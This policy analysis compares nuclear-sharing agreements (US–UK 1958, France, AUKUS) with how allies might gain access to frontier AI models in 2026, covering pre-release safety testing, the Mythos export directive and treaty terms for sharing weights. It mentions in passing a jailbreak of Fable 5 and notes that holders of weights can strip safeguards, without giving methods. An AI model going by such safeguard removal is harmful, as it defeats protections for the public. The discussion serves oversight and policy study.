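Joining NATO does not automatically give a country access to nuclear information. In September 2013 President Barack Obama had to make a separate finding about Croatia, which had joined the alliance four years earlier, and send the NATO agreement to Congress for the sixty-day waiting period. He argued that access would give Croatia the same standing on nuclear matters as the other parties and make the alliance more cohesive. His message to Congress also included the agreement's security and technical annexes, which NATO had declassified in 1998 and 2000. The corresponding annexes to the US–UK Agreement have not been published.

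### Telling the French what would fail

The United States secretly began helping France with its nuclear forces in the early 1970s, under President Nixon, first with missiles and later with warheads. Henry Kissinger discussed the help with the French defence minister, Robert Galley, in the summer of 1973, while he was restricting the intelligence shared with Britain. The American political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the arrangement in *Foreign Policy* in 1989, after interviewing American and French officials.

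Part of the help was known as negative guidance. French scientists described an approach they were considering, and the Americans warned them if it would fail but did not offer a better design. In principle France still had to find the answer itself, but a warning can save a great deal of work. Suppose a laboratory has eight possible designs and needs a year to test each one. If the Americans rule out six of them, the laboratory saves six years of work.

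The legality of the advice was doubtful, because a warning based on American test results would seem to count as Restricted Data, and the 1961 agreement did not cover it. By then France could probably have passed the substantial progress test, so Nixon could have sought a new agreement that covered the advice. But he would have had to send that agreement to Congress, and French leaders would have had to explain to their voters why a supposedly independent force needed American advice.

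In 1996 the United States and France agreed to exchange information on keeping their warheads safe and reliable without test explosions. France had carried out its last test that January. The agreement was much less extensive than Britain's agreement with the United States, and France did not come to depend on American parts for its warheads.

The French case therefore gives some support to the view that the United States rewards success, since it helped France with warheads only after France had built a hydrogen bomb. But the help was limited, and France had to wait for a president who wanted to give it.

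### Submarine reactors for Australia

Australia has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars it from acquiring any. In September 2021 it formed AUKUS, a partnership with Britain and the United States whose main project is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines armed with conventional weapons. The United States plans to sell Australia at least three from the early 2030s. Australia and Britain will then build a new class based on a British design, with American technology.

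The first AUKUS agreement on propulsion took effect in February 2022. It let Britain and the United States share secret information about naval reactors with Australia and with each other, so that Australian officials could train and work out what a submarine programme would require. It did not let them send equipment. The three governments signed a second agreement in August 2024, which replaced the first when it took effect in January 2025. It covers the reactors and their fuel, as well as the information needed to build, operate, maintain and dispose of the submarines.

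Under the new agreement, Australia will receive the nuclear fuel inside complete, welded power units, and it may not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme. It must manage the spent fuel and other radioactive waste itself, and compensate its partners for losses from nuclear risks connected with the submarines. Britain accepted a similar duty to compensate in 1958 and was released from it the same year Australia took it on.

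Britain and the United States also protected their own fleets. Cooperation must not weaken either country's submarine programme, and any of the three governments can leave with a year's notice. A separate American law requires the president to certify to Congress, before selling a submarine, that the sale will not degrade American undersea forces. So Australia could spend years preparing for submarines that a later president declines to sell.

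Critics worry more about the fuel than about the information. American and British submarines use highly enriched uranium, which could also be used in a bomb. International rules allow a state without nuclear weapons to withdraw nuclear material from normal inspections while the material powers a submarine, and another country might use this exception to hide a weapons programme. The three governments reply that the sealed units containing the fuel would be very hard to open unnoticed, and that Australia has no plant that could turn the fuel into weapon material. Australia has also been negotiating special verification arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. These safeguards may work well for Australia and still set an awkward precedent, because a country that makes its own fuel could claim the same exception without accepting the same limits.

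Another ally, Canada, had sought submarine technology earlier. In 1987 it announced that it wanted nuclear-powered submarines and considered a British design. That design contained American technology, so Britain needed American consent to sell it. The US Navy was reluctant. President Ronald Reagan eventually promised to help, but Canada dropped the plan in 1989 because of its cost.

American officials described AUKUS in 2021 as a one-off. In October 2025, President Trump announced that South Korea could build a nuclear-powered submarine too. The substantial progress test would not prevent the United States from sharing reactor information with South Korea, but the two countries would need an agreement covering military reactors, which Congress would have to review.

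## What access to frontier AI do allied governments have now?

The United States could not share submarine reactor secrets with Australia until the governments had signed an agreement and Congress had reviewed it. Allied governments get access to frontier AI models much less formally, because private companies own the models and may share them with foreigners unless American authorities object. Britain probably has the best access of any ally, and that access depends on voluntary agreements with the developers. In 2026 the US government interfered with allied access twice, with a legal order in June and a request reported in September.

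### Testing before release

Britain created AISI, its AI testing body, in 2023. Under voluntary agreements, the main developers let AISI test models before release, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They add that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this.

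The American testing body, CAISI, has agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. These agreements are voluntary too, and The Next Web reported that CAISI has no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff. American testers therefore have no more formal right to a model than British ones, although their government has other ways to put pressure on an American company.

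CAISI told Reuters that developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards stripped back. Testers need such versions because a public model's refusal to help with a cyberattack doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got round the refusal. AISI has also used a less restricted model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI was running Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber tests in July 2026. Mythos 5 has weaker safeguards than Fable 5, the version Anthropic made for general use.

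None of this testing requires the weights, because a developer can give testers hosted access to a less restricted version.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the first Claude Mythos model on 7 April 2026. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it offered the model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. The dozens of partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco, according to GovExec (2026).

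The US government influenced who could join well before it used any legal power. Anthropic asked whether it could consult a wider circle of partners and was told it could not, according to *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI*, an article in The Strategist, an Australian security institute's publication.

The programme opened to Europe on 2 June, after weeks of negotiation between Anthropic and the EU. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the organisations that gained access. It names the model as Mythos 5, but Anthropic launched that version about a week later, so the Europeans probably began with an earlier one. They could use the model to search their own software for flaws, but Anthropic kept the weights.

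On the same day, President Trump issued an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit their most capable models to the government for 30 days before general release. Officials had reportedly considered 90 days, but companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the government would see each model before any other "trusted partner", and that a classified threshold would determine which models the scheme covered. Allied governments would therefore get access only after the US government, if at all, and would not know the threshold.

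### The June export controls

Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government cut off the Europeans' access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a directive to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not easily block only foreign nationals, so the next day it suspended both models for everyone.

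The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. According to *Check before launch*, by the American think tank Third Way, another company had found one in Fable 5 and told administration officials, who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Third Way adds that no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 more dangerous than other models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say the reason given was overstated.

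The government then withdrew the directive in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected companies and agencies, all of them American. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the directive, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. European partners regained access to Mythos, and AISI was testing it within weeks.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI complied without a legal order, though it had just seen one take a competitor's models off the market.

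### What export law says about weights

American export law controls the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why Lutnick's letter could cover Anthropic's foreign staff.

The Biden administration included a rule on model weights in its January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule covered only the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about five times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights almost anywhere, except for most transfers to recipients based in eighteen close partners, including Britain and Australia. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and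 not enforce it.

When the Mythos dispute began, the government was therefore not enforcing any rule written for weights. The June directive relied on another power, probably section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. RUSI, a British defence institute, quotes the directive's justification as concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, which is the language of that section. Section 1758 allows the Commerce Department to impose an interim control by informing a company that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule.

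The power less clearly covers hosted access. The Act refers to exporting technology, but a foreigner who uses a hosted model never gets the weights. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the Commerce Department had generally treated the use of someone else's computers as a service, not as an export of the software on them. A government lawyer could reply that a model's answers may contain controlled technology, such as a method of attacking a power grid.

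The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress, even though his own executive order had ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic complied with the order against Mythos and the government lifted it within three weeks, which left little time for a court to rule on whether Trump had the authority. The Act also exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review.

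Transferring the weights themselves would more clearly count as an export, since it means sending a file abroad. But a company may apparently send weights to a close ally unless the government intervenes, whereas nuclear Restricted Data may not leave the United States unless an agreement and a presidential finding allow it.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved partners, all in the United States. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had not given the model to the institute (AISI), which it had never bypassed before. Similar American bodies did get the model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Anthropic said publicly that it was working with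 the US government to include more partners at home and abroad, but it gave AISI no explanation, according to an earlier Bloomberg report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

A partial explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official justified the request "because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every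 new frontier model.

This is hard to reconcile with AISI's own testing. According to Mint, its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the policy did not cover every model, or American testers had finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release too. The second possibility would make the policy much less of a burden, because a delay of a few weeks matters a great deal to AISI only if the model is already in use by the time it can test it.

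The order of events is also unclear. Some reports say Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, but the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's story. The request may have come before the release, or Anthropic may have acted on its own after what happened in June. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model. Other reports name only Mythos 5.1.

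### The October reversal and what followed

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and would again let developers share models with AISI before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

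The *Telegraph* credited Narayan's lobbying. Narayan mentioned a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers announced no written American commitment, so a later request could presumably end the access as quickly as the first did.

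Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for longer, since 1 September. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian summary of the *Telegraph* story, lists Anthropic among the companies whose models AISI would now receive before release. Pre-release access helps with future models, but Mythos 5.1 had already been released.

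In November a House of Commons committee examined the weakness the dispute exposed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Such a law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not make an American company disobey an American export order. The committee notes that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction.

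On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The offer covers British skill in testing, but Britain has no American models to share. Burnham also told MPs that independent experts might work inside the AI companies to check how they manage risks, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Testers there would see more than they can by sending questions from London, but they would still need the companies' permission.

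AISI has something to bargain with. The Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, carried by WSOC-TV in late November, puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. The report calls that body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. On either figure, the British do much more testing than the Americans could easily replace, which may be one reason the White House gave way.

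### How allies have reacted

British analysts mostly criticised the US for being unpredictable. Chatham House argued in July that restricting foreign access, including access by allied safety institutes, weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. RUSI accepts that some models warrant tiered access, but objects that a few officials now decide who gets access to which models, using criteria that outsiders cannot see. In August the administration reportedly completed its framework for frontier models and declined to publish it, which strengthened RUSI's objection.

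The Strategist is more sympathetic to Washington. It argues that any country that builds such models will want to control who has access to them, and that a government with its own hackers has little reason to help rivals repair the flaws those hackers use. It compares frontier models to American fighter aircraft, since the United States allowed Australia to buy the F-35 but not the F-22. It advises Australia to seek privileged access through the alliance, perhaps by negotiation between governments, and to offer minerals and computing sites that the Americans need.

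Unlike Britain, the EU has a law, the AI Act, that lets its AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them. But RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the office because it is also their regulator. Britain's AISI, which cannot penalise developers, may get more from them by asking than the EU does with its legal powers. Those powers would not have helped in June, because Anthropic could hardly have obeyed both the EU and the US government.

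The other response is to build models at home. The European Commission proposed measures to expand Europe's computing infrastructure, and a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want several medium-sized countries to pool their resources to train one. They admit that Europe has only about a tenth of America's AI computing capacity, and that the newest methods of training across several sites have not yet been shown to work at the largest scale. These plans are therefore unlikely to replace American models soon.

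Allied governments also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced models at the G7 summit in June. According to RUSI, the leaders who met Trump and the AI companies there did not discuss the export directive, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

### Has any ally received the weights?

No public report describes an allied government receiving the weights of a closed frontier model to keep and run as it chose.

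| Government body | What it could use in 2026 | Fewer safeguards? | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Models before release, for testing | Often | None reported |
| US Defense Department | Models on classified networks | Unknown | Probably installed copies, on undisclosed terms |
| AISI (UK) | Models before release, for testing | Yes, for Mythos 5 | None reported |
| ENISA and NATO | Mythos, for defending their own systems | Probably | None reported |

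The events of June are better evidence that allied governments don't hold the weights than the absence of any public report of a transfer. A letter to one company in California ended European access to Mythos within a day, which would have been impossible if ENISA or NATO had held the weights. Narayan's remark about relying on someone else's technology suggests the same. Intelligence agencies could have shared a copy secretly, but the British government would have had less reason to lobby for AISI to test Mythos 5.1 if it already had its own copy.

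The US government may not hold many weights either. Reuters reported in May that seven companies had agreed to deploy their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Those networks are separate from the public internet, so the companies presumably have to install copies on approved hardware, and they may well keep control of them. The commentator Wiblin speculates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that China may be stealing weights from American companies and so have fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. In 1958 Eisenhower's government owned the warhead drawings it gave to Britain, whereas a president who wanted to give Britain a frontier model now would first have to get it from a company.

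NATO may be moving towards closer access to frontier AI. Zvi's November newsletter, *AI #195*, lists a partnership between OpenAI and NATO, which could mean anything from ordinary subscriptions to a copy of a model installed on NATO's own computers.

Allied governments can already download the weights of open models, and the best of these are not far behind closed frontier models. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A model that trails the frontier by half a year would be good enough for many government purposes, but it is less useful to a cyber defender whose attackers have the newest model, or to a tester who needs to know what the next release can do.

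## Which of the agreement's terms could govern model weights?

The June 2026 cut-off gave allied governments good reason to want something firmer than a company's goodwill. Several writers have proposed arrangements for them, some of which borrow from nuclear or defence history, but none published so far appears to build on the 1958 Agreement.

### Proposals for sharing among allies

Belfield has the most detailed plan, in which the US government, its allies and the leading companies would jointly pay for huge computing clusters and train frontier models there. His preferred model is the F-35 programme, in which Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors build a fighter aircraft for the United States and paying allies. Partner countries fall into three tiers, which differ in how much they contribute, how much technology they receive and how early they get access. He rejects CERN, the European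 particle physics laboratory, as a model because frontier AI has too much military value for a project that includes rivals. Belfield ranks a partnership with allies above a private or purely American project for legitimacy and safety, but last for feasibility.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series on the race to build AI far beyond human ability, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that a coalition of democracies might develop such AI under something like the 1943 Quebec Agreement. That precedent may not reassure allies, since Congress banned the sharing of nuclear information in 1946 without knowing that the agreement existed.

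Other plans start from the allies' weak position. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, Merchant (2026) argues that Australia cannot build frontier models and should negotiate for models as good as the ones Americans can use at home, and for reliable American computing capacity in Australia for sensitive work. She would seek commitments from the US government, the AI companies and the data centre operators to make withdrawing access politically difficult. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey defend their plan for a jointly built model partly by arguing that a country that only receives a model has no say in how its developers train it.

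In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) take a position between these two. They apply the idea of nuclear "latency" to AI. Japan has the plutonium and industry to make a bomb fairly quickly but has not done so, and they think Europe should likewise be able to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis.

None of these plans covers the situation the Agreement was written for, in which one government gives a secret to another and both keep working separately. Comparing the treaty's terms with what sharing weights would require is therefore new, and nobody has yet tested the results in print or in negotiation.

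### A drawing or a finished weapon?

Weights do not fit exactly into any of the Agreement's three categories (designs, materials and finished weapons). Like designs, they are easy to copy and hard to take back. But a British physicist who studied the Mark 28 blueprints learned how the warhead worked and could use that knowledge to design the next one. A ministry that receives a weights file can run the model immediately, but without the training data, the code and the developers' methods, it learns little about how to train a successor.

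In this respect the weights file is closer to a finished weapon, which the Agreement does not allow the parties to transfer, or to the sealed power units that Australia will receive for its submarines. The counterpart of design information would be the training methods. Britain in 1958 had factories and plutonium but lacked the best weapon designs. Most allies today would lack the means to train a frontier model even if they were given the methods. Merchant cites an estimate of around US$500 billion for frontier development. If the United States copied the treaty literally, it would share training methods that few allies could use and withhold the weights, which they could use.

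So any arrangement for weights would have to drop the ban on finished products and rely more heavily on the other terms.

### The supplier's finding on risk

Under Article I, the supplier must find that sharing will promote its own defence and security without unreasonable risk. This test could apply to weights almost word for word, but gathering the facts for it would be difficult.

Engineers who hand over a drawing know what it shows, but Belfield points out that governments often learn what an AI system can do only after its developers have trained or even released it. American officials might approve the transfer of a model and later discover that it can do something they would never have shared. They could refuse to send the next version, but the ally would still have the weights of the first.

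They would also have to judge the model with its safeguards off, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. The two governments' testers already know how to do this. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer had promised to release the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the testers compared it with closed American models running without their system-level safeguards, to measure the most those models could do.

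An official clearing a report on explosives can remove the pages Britain does not need. Weights come as one file, and developers cannot reliably remove only the part that helps with, say, attacks on power grids. The supplier could send a smaller model, or one trained for a narrower job, but this would still be a cruder way to limit what is shared than removing pages. Officials would probably refuse more requests, or accept more risk with each one they approved.

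The nuclear rule requiring two departments to make the finding jointly seems worth copying. For model weights, the two could be Commerce, which controls exports, and Defense, which knows more about the threats. Both could draw on CAISI's tests. If the same rule applied to withdrawing a model, neither department could cut off an ally on its own.

### Limits on use

Article V C limits the use of shared information to mutual defence, unless the treaty authorises another use or the two governments agree to one. This limit suits a warhead drawing, which has few other uses. It would be harder to apply to model weights, because a ministry could use the same model for defence work, such as searching a submarine's software for flaws, and for other work, such as drafting a speech or answering letters about pensions.

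Strictly limiting the model to defence use would therefore waste most of what the ally received, and officials would be tempted to ignore the limit. With no limit, Britain could use an American company's product throughout its hospitals and tax offices without paying for it. A better agreement would name the organisations that may use the model and the computers it may run on, and forbid the uses that would hurt the company most, such as selling access or training a competitor. A separate agreement could cover wider civil use and set a price for it.

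Article II lets the supplier share only what is necessary, a test that may be more useful here than the purpose limit. Hosted access is enough for most purposes, including most of AISI's testing. An ally might need the weights themselves if its questions to a hosted model would reveal secrets, or if a war might cut its connection to American computers. American officials could accept both reasons.

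They would find it harder to accept that Britain needs the weights as insurance against American officials. But the United States also has an interest in Britain having that insurance. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), a summary of Woodward and Rogoyski's paper, uses satellite navigation as a warning to the producing countries. The possibility that Washington might deny the GPS signal was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo. An American official who wanted to prevent the same expensive duplication in AI could argue that a secure British copy of the weights "promotes" American security.

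### Fine-tuned and distilled models

The third-party rule would be hard to apply to weights, mainly because it is difficult to tell what still counts as an American secret after British engineers have worked on them.

Suppose the Royal Navy receives an American model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on the Navy's own maintenance records. This slightly changes many of the numbers in the file, which now contains some British secrets but keeps nearly all of the original model's abilities. Article VII covers only what the supplier "made available", so a lawyer might argue that the changed file was British. A rule for weights would have to treat any modified version of the file as the original. Britain would want a promise in return that the Americans could not demand the modified file, because it might reveal how often submarines break down.

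Distillation, in which engineers train a smaller model to imitate a large model's answers to many questions, is harder to regulate. The smaller model is derived from the large one, much as a British scientist's graph is derived from American test results. It contains none of the large model's weights, but unlike the graph, it can do part of what the large model does.

Models built on other developers' open weights now spread freely. Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION models, for instance, build on open-weight models from Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China, and Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to follow this example. Under a third-party rule, Singapore would have needed US permission before giving anyone the versions built on Meta's models.

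A rule against sharing any model that had learned from the American model's output would be too broad. It would soon cover most models Britain made, because officials would use the American model to write documents that end up in later training data. The two governments could instead limit the rule to models that engineers deliberately train to imitate the shared one, and require each side to keep records of its training data. Like the nuclear rule, this would depend a good deal on honesty.

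The model's ordinary answers need a rule as well. If the model finds a flaw in a browser that half of Europe uses, Britain should be able to send France the repair. But it would be reasonable to require American consent before Britain passed on a working attack that exploits the flaw.

### Which allies would qualify?

The 1958 substantial progress test allowed warhead help only for an ally that could already make a variety of atomic weapons by itself. An equivalent test for AI would exclude every ally, including Britain, which has strong researchers but no independent frontier developer. The original test was justified because sharing with Britain created no new nuclear power. That justification would not apply to AI, because an ally that receives frontier weights gains a capability it did not have.

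Ward-Jackson and McBride propose an easier entry condition for their European coalition. Each country would need a minimum ability to work with open models, in a national laboratory, a strong company or something similar. For Britain, they suggest an enlarged AISI or the government's Incubator for AI. They intend the condition to give the coalition practical capability, not to prevent the spread of dangerous models. Still, it would suit a sharing agreement, because an ally without that ability could neither test the weights nor use them well.

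The more important test would be whether the ally can protect the weights. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached even the third, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders. If Congress required allies to meet the fourth or fifth level, a British ministry might have to guard an American model better than its owner does. That would be awkward but not unreasonable, since a second copy gives spies another place to steal the weights from.

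A security test would also encourage better behaviour than the nuclear test, because to pass it an ally would have to vet its staff and secure its data centres rather than build nuclear weapons.

### What Britain could offer

In 1958 American officials found British work they wanted, and Britain later supplied tonnes of plutonium. Today the United States does not need British weights. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes Britain's long-standing expectation that closeness to Washington will give it access to frontier technology. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) suggests this no longer holds, because the Trump administration expects allies to help it win the AI race and does not consider shared values enough.

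Testing is the best thing Britain can offer. Britain was one of only a few countries that could evaluate Mythos at first, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*. The UK and US AI safety institutes signed a memorandum in 2024 on joint tests, shared research, access to models and staff exchanges, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The partnership was still producing joint work in the summer of 2026, as Kimi K3 shows. But the memorandum did not prevent the White House's request in September.

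The grant-back terms in Article IX would suit this kind of work. If AISI used American weights to find a jailbreak or invent a better safeguard, it could give the result to the developer without charge and keep the right to use it. The treaty's terms benefit governments, but here the main beneficiary would be a company, so the British government might reasonably ask for a discount in return.

Merchant recommends that Australia's AI safety institute concentrate on national security, using Australian intelligence about what adversaries can do, since the Americans can get general testing elsewhere. By the same reasoning, British testers are most valuable to the United States where they know something American testers do not.

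Offering computing sites would give Britain only limited bargaining power. Under an agreement reached in London, American companies would build capacity in Britain and run OpenAI's models there. Tech Policy Press' *Britain Doesn’t Need a $1 Trillion Company, It Needs a Trillion-Dollar System* calls this "delegated custody", because control of the weights and the timing of updates stay outside Britain. Britain could not use the sites without the companies. It would have some bargaining power because moving a data centre takes years, and Merchant would make approval of new ones depend on promises about access.

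Data may be worth more, especially where the British government has records that no company can buy. The UK government's *Joint declaration of intent between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* and Ukraine suggests possible terms. It provides for the two countries to develop models together for military use, share data securely, and respect each other's control over their own data. An American company might accept similar terms in return for, say, decades of sonar recordings, though the Royal Navy would have to be sure that a model trained on the recordings could not reveal them.

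Some allies have more bargaining power than Britain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines that the leading chip manufacturer cannot do without, and Britain has nothing as hard to replace. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a RAND report, adds that restrictions on ASML's sales to China reduce the revenue that funds research benefiting American AI hardware. The Dutch are therefore already losing money because of American policy, and could ask for something in return.

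### Leaving when models age in months

Either government can end the exchange of nuclear information with a year's notice, and the recipient keeps what it already has. The notice period and the rule that the recipient keeps what it has would both work differently for AI.

A warhead design stays useful for years. Red Snow served for eleven, and its design would still have worked if the Americans had stopped cooperating in 1962. Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset", because without updates the holder falls further behind as the frontier advances. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If updates stopped in January, by midsummer anyone could probably download a model about as good at those tasks as the ministry's copy.

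A right to updates would therefore matter more for model weights than it did for warheads, and a right to keep weights already received would matter less. Anthropic launched three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026, so a year's notice of withdrawal could entitle an ally to several more models after the United States had decided to leave, which no president is likely to promise. Ninety days might be more realistic, with a duty to deliver any version that American government departments receive in that time.

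Even that would protect an ally only from a formal exit. If the supplier had to make a new risk finding for every version, as Article I implies, it could simply stop making those findings. The supplier could also cut off allies without thinking about them. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, the administration acted in June for domestic cybersecurity reasons, used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. A duty to consult allies for even two or three days before any suspension would not have given Britain a veto, but Washington would have had to contact London before cutting off the models, and might then have issued a narrower order.

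Open models are the obvious fallback for allies, but access to them may also depend on the US government. The University of Surrey reports that the United States has considered restricting the use of Chinese open models at home. If it asked allies to do the same, it would control access to both their main models and their fallback.

### The company owns the file

Unlike the warhead blueprints of 1958, model weights belong to the companies that trained them, so a president who signed a treaty promising them to Britain would be promising property the government does not own. No American law makes weights secret from the moment they exist. Anthropic may therefore delete or sell the weights of Mythos or, unless the government intervenes, publish them.

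The company would have good reasons to refuse. Its weights are its main product, an ally with its own copy might buy fewer subscriptions, and a leak from a British data centre could destroy much of their value. Britain could promise compensation, as it once did for damage caused by its American submarine reactor, but the sums would be large. Belfield put the total cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion in 2024, and Woodward and Rogoyski say that costs at the leading edge grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a frontier model trained in 2026 would cost very roughly $4 billion to $12 billion, not counting any lost sales.

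The Agreement contains one precedent for private involvement, the sale of a submarine reactor by an American company on terms that the governments had set. This is probably a better model for weights than the exchange of designs. However, the US Navy had paid for the reactor's development and American law already controlled its technology, so the manufacturer could hardly have refused to sell it. But private investors paid for Mythos, a problem that Belfield's partnership would solve in future by putting public money into training, as with the F-35.

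Ownership also matters less if the government already influences every release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Mythos set a precedent, well short of nationalisation, for releases in which access, custody, monitoring and coordination with government are central from the start. A company that already asks Washington who may use its model might not object much if Washington suggested another user.

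### Legislation, contract or licence

Congress could make frontier weights secret from creation. Companies could still sell AI services under such a law, because customers can use a hosted model without access to its weights. But every engineer who handled the weights would need a security clearance, and many of the companies' engineers are foreign. Developers of open models could no longer publish frontier weights. The companies would probably sue over property rights and free speech. Officials would also have to keep declassifying models, because freely available ones might match a secret model within months.

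A narrower law seems more sensible. Congress could let the government acquire a copy of a model for fair payment and pass it to named allies for agreed purposes. The government would then own something it could share, as it did in 1958. American companies would dislike this law too, but it would affect only a few models.

Sharing weights by contract would need no new law. Britain could buy a copy from the company, or the US government could buy a licence that allowed it to share the model with allies. The company would set the price and the security conditions, and it might insist on an expiry date. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends a similar time limit on access for outside researchers. But contracts can leave users unprotected. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access in June 2026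 and had no remedy under their contracts. They recommend guarantees between governments instead. They also warn that companies which depend on constant new investment may run out of money, so a careful buyer would want a neutral third party to hold a copy in case the supplier failed.

An export licence addresses the risk of government interference but not the issue of ownership, because it allows a company to send weights abroad but cannot force it to. The Commerce Department could write the treaty's main terms into a licence as conditions, including who may use the weights, how users must protect them and whether users may pass them on. Allies could not rely on a licence alone, because Commerce kept the power to withdraw access even after it lifted the June controls, according to Axios.

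| | Can it make the company hand over the weights? | How would it bind the ally? | What could undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Yes, probably with compensation | Through an agreement between governments | A later Act or a court |
| Contract | No, the company must agree | As a customer | An export order or the company's failure |
| Export licence | No, it only gives permission | Through conditions on the licence | The Commerce Department, within days |

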